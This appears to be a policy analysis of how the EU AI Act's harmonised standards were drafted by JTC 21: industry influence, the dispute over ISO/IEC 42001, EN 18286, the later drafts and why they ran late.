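Critics think industry favours the international standards because they demand less. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards "as close to international standards as possible", and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. An anonymous expert who worked on both committees said lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC texts as recommendations because requirements cost industry money. The expert also said large US technology companies had pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, which became one of JTC 21's main disputes.

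Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to work out who sits on JTC 21, since CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. It identified 143 people.

| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies make up 55% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified as members of the JTC21 committee. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for "JTC21" and could not confirm that everyone who claimed membership had it. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the sample misses at least a quarter of them. Consultants have an obvious reason to report their membership, because it advertises their services, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

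Published membership lists show that corporate interests held 56% of the places on the national AI committee in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in its February 2026 reply, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because some consultants call themselves independent. The Commission still defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

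Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about the process. In a November 2026 decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

None of this shows that industry's arguments are wrong. Much of the evidence about motives comes from anonymous interviews by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a standard can be good even if a company benefits from it. The criticism that the standards are weak also applies more to ISO/IEC 23894 than to ISO/IEC 42001, which does set requirements.

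"Industry" is also too broad a term. More than half of the corporate representatives that Corporate Europe Observatory found came from European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative. Nearly a quarter came from US corporations, a few of which had several representatives. Microsoft and IBM had four each. A US company that sells one product worldwide would benefit greatly from a single international standard. A European company that sells mainly at home may care more about having a standard that gives it the presumption of conformity, even if nobody uses that standard elsewhere.

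European exporters fall somewhere in between, which may explain Bitkom's position. Of its members, 82% have their headquarters in Germany and only 7% in the US, so it would be a mistake to treat its paper as simply the view of American technology companies. (Bitkom also counts nearly all the "global players" as members, and headquarters say little about who has influence.)

The benefit to small firms is less clear. The ICC says international standards lower their barriers to entry, but Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that international compatibility mostly helps companies that operate in several jurisdictions. Small Business Standards, the EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the European texts on risk management, quality management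 and conformity assessment.

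## How the European committee came to write its own standards

JTC 21 wrote its first plan, CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), in March 2022, 14 months before the Commission's request. Under the plan, the committee would first look for documents that ISO/IEC and other bodies had published or were drafting, and consider adopting them. It would write "homegrown" documents where nobody else was doing the work and Europe had its own needs, including those related to fundamental rights, the proposed AI Act and related laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

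JTC 21 estimated that a European standard takes three to five years to develop, but it expected the Act to require finished standards by the end of 2024, less than three years away. Adopting existing texts would have been the quickest option.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Most public information about the dispute comes from interviews that Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025. Its main source is an anonymous expert, active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, who described the push by large US companies to make ISO/IEC 42001 the quality management standard for the Act. The expert thought a generic management system designed before the Act "was never going to work". According to the expert, the committee eventually agreed to start a European project and go through the text line by line, diverging from international standards only where they had to.

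Hallensleben, the committee's chair, spoke on the record and raised the same mismatch between organisations and products as the JRC.

The same anonymous expert described a second conflict, over ISO's definition of risk, which ISO/IEC standards are expected to use. The expert said the definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. Nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

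Corporate Europe Observatory says the quality management work was delayed by over a year. It gives no source for the figure, but the dates are consistent with it. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the earliest public record of the European project being under way is from August 2024, 15 months later.

There is weaker evidence that companies caused delays on purpose. Some interviewees suggested it, but the only one quoted on this, an anonymous expert from a non-profit, said only that there was "a big push to do things at ISO". A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 was also its editor in JTC 21, which shows that the company was closely involved but not that it obstructed the work.

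### What the committee had decided by September 2024

In September 2024, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, "due to the specificities of the European context". It also reported that the committee had approved European projects on quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs the newsletter's secretariat, and a JTC 21 task group reviews its contents.

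The newsletter included JTC 21's internal dashboard of 31 August, which the committee published because of the unusual public interest in its work. It shows a mixture of routes:

| Subject | Route in August 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management | European-only |
| Trustworthiness (including human oversight, accuracy and robustness) | European-only |
| Quality management | European-only, building on ISO/IEC 42001 and others |
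| Conformity assessment | European-only |
| Cybersecurity | European-only |
| Datasets and bias | European-only, plus adoption of ISO/IEC data quality standards |
| Logging | Parallel development, led by ISO |
| Transparency taxonomy | Parallel development, led by ISO |
| Evaluation of language-processing systems | Parallel development, led by ISO |
| Basic AI terminology | ISO/IEC standards adopted |

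According to the entry for ISO/IEC 42001, members had approved a proposal to start adopting the standard, with Belgium voting against, but had not yet decided whether they still needed to. The entry ends with "Will not be harmonised by the EC." The committee could still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but it did not expect the Commission to give it legal effect.

JTC 21's stated policy was still to base its work on international texts wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated from the dashboard that more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Not every European document stemmed from an objection to international content. For example, SC 42 offered to develop a technical report on data governance jointly, but JTC 21's own draft was already too far along.

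### Faster drafting and the break with ISO/IEC

When the first deadline arrived in April 2025, CEN and CENELEC did not expect to finish until 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). The committee also missed the replacement deadline in August.

On 30 September, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes further measures from the boards' meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the full working groups would then see for final comments. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the final vote if the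 public enquiry had gone well, in which case JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

This saved time but somewhat weakened consensus. A trade union or small company could still comment on a draft, but its comment might have no effect until the standard was revised. ETUC reported in November 2025 that some JTC 21 experts had objected and that the chair had drawn up an implementation plan to take their concerns into account.

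The decision also had consequences outside Europe. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 27 October 2025) reported that the ISO/IEC committee had refused to develop two important standards for the Act in parallel with CEN and CENELEC. The US and others opposed CEN's leadership. This refusal was over procedure, whereas JTC 21 had turned down joint work in 2024 because of its content. Countries outside Europe had an understandable reason to object, since parallel development gives them a say only if both sides follow the usual steps.

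Cooperation did not stop altogether. The joint logging standard went to its international ballot in November as planned.

### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

The quality management standard, EN 18286, moved quickly once drafting was under way. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC held a final vote, although the new rules might have allowed them to skip it. The vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's standard. They adopted the standard on 12 July and announced its publication by the end of the month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

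The draft that CEN sent to enquiry differs considerably from ISO/IEC 42001. It uses "quality" to mean compliance with the regulatory requirements, while ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Employers might be happy with the CV-screening tool from the earlier example even though it wrongly rejects qualified parents, but under the draft their satisfaction would not count towards its quality. The draft also adopts the Act's concept of risk and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm.

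The draft would require the CV vendor to:

- identify every legal requirement that applies to its tool, and keep the list under review
- write a compliance strategy that covers the Act's requirements for the tool itself, such as data quality and human oversight
- choose, for each of those requirements, whether to rely on harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own solution
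- monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may already do some of this. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers pick from a list of controls, and Adam Leon Smith, the project's editor, explains that a harmonised standard cannot do that. The vendor must monitor its tool, though it can decide how.

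EN 18286 covers management procedures, so it doesn't set a limit on how many parents the tool may wrongly reject. The standards on risk management and logging are still drafts, so the vendor can't yet choose a harmonised standard for either subject in its compliance strategy. It can gain a presumption that its quality management system complies, but it must still prove that the tool itself meets the requirements.

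Annex D of the enquiry draft is a one-page table that shows companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 which procedures they may be able to reuse. It is informative, so it sets no requirements, and a match between two clauses does not mean that a procedure written for one satisfies the other. For example, a company's risk procedure could match the right clause and still measure only risks to the company.

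JTC 21 also went ahead with ISO/IEC 42001. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the text was proposed for direct adoption, with an enquiry open until 12 February 2026, and that EN 18286 was intended as the harmonised standard. European companies could therefore end up with two European standards on managing AI, only one of which helps them under the Act.

### The remaining drafts and the new dates

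The risk management draft, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after its original target date. CEN plans to publish it on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management*. The draft's scope excludes the organizational risks that ISO/IEC 23894 covers: "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." Providers must set objective criteria for the risks they accept, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels, so the CV vendor would still choose its own limit.

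The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, followed on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. In late 2025 the draft was also meant to cover transparency and human oversight, but the enquiry text covers only logging. Some of its requirements depend on the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and it adds others that follow from the Act. For instance, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until that harm can be identified and traced to its cause.

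The Commission had begun to assess drafts before the public enquiry instead of waiting for the finished standard. In late 2025 it reviewed the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, and asked for a series of improvements, so the drafters undertook what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". A Slovenian copy of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) is dated 1 July 2026, which suggests that the new version had reached enquiry by then.

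By this time legislators had decided to move the dates for high-risk AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, the European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead:

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
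| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention late guidance as well as the late standards. They also mention that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires.

The new timetable is still tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about two and a half months after publication. At that pace, it would cite the risk management standard five or six months before the rules start to apply to providers of recruitment software, and the logging standard three or four months before. DIGITALEUROPE had said companies usually need at least 12 months.

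### How much the JRC influenced the committee

The chronology only partly supports the idea that JTC 21 wrote its own standards because the JRC found the international ones inadequate. JTC 21 provided for European standards in March 2022, when the only JRC study on the subject was the favourable one of 2021. In their May 2023 report, Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote that JTC 21 already planned European work on many of the gaps they had found, and described their aim as supporting the standardisers. The JRC's best-known publication, the brief of October 2024, appeared after the committee had declined joint work on risk management and started the quality management project, so it can't have caused either decision.

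The evidence of influence is stronger for ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2024 the AI Office and the JRC presented their objections to it in a webinar, and by the end of August the dashboard recorded that the Commission would not harmonise it. Smith writes that the standard is not part of the harmonisation process because of what the AI Office indicated that May. As editor of the European alternative, he is not neutral, but he was well placed to know why the project existed.

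The dashboard also contains a small piece of direct evidence that the JRC was involved in at least some decisions about the standards' content. It records JTC 21's decision to cover accuracy thresholds in its trustworthiness standard, with a note that "alignment on scope/depth with EC/JRC" was needed.

None of this evidence separates the JRC's influence from the Commission's. Commission officials co-wrote the JRC's May 2023 report, and the Commission alone decides which standards to cite. If it had been willing to cite ISO/IEC 42001, the JRC's objections would have been much easier to ignore. The expert who told Corporate Europe Observatory about the dispute over risk attributed the change to applying the definition to a law, and did not mention the JRC. It seems most likely that the Act's requirements pushed JTC 21 towards European standards, and that the JRC's analysis helped the Commission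 explain why ISO/IEC 42001 in particular was not sufficient.

### Why the standards were late

Developing standards in parallel with ISO was not reliably faster than writing them in Europe alone. Europe may have lost time on the risk management draft, which is European-only and very late. But EN 18286 is also European-only, and it was the first standard to be finished. Although the dispute delayed its start, it reached public enquiry about three weeks before the ISO-led logging standard. The ISO-led transparency taxonomy also suffered "important administrative delays", according to ETUC. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have been faster, but it would have left the Act's requirements uncovered.

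If Corporate Europe Observatory's account is right, industry resistance probably delayed EN 18286, the quality management standard. Without the dispute, that standard might have appeared in 2025. But resistance is a poor explanation for the delay as a whole, because providers would still be waiting for the standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity.

Other evidence also suggests that drafting by consensus was slow. In their 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC said that gathering stakeholders' views takes time and that many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. In December 2025 the risk management group was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Although around 200 participants registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, the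 group writing the dataset standard was still asking for more contributions, according to ETUC.

The deadlines were also unrealistic. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with an original deadline of April 2025, although the law's text was not final until 2024. JTC 21's own estimate was three to five years, which meant delivery between May 2026 and May 2028. EN 18286 appeared in July 2026, and CEN plans to publish the risk management and logging standards in spring 2027, all within that range. Disputes and inexperience slowed the work, but even a smoothly run committee would probably have missed the original deadline.
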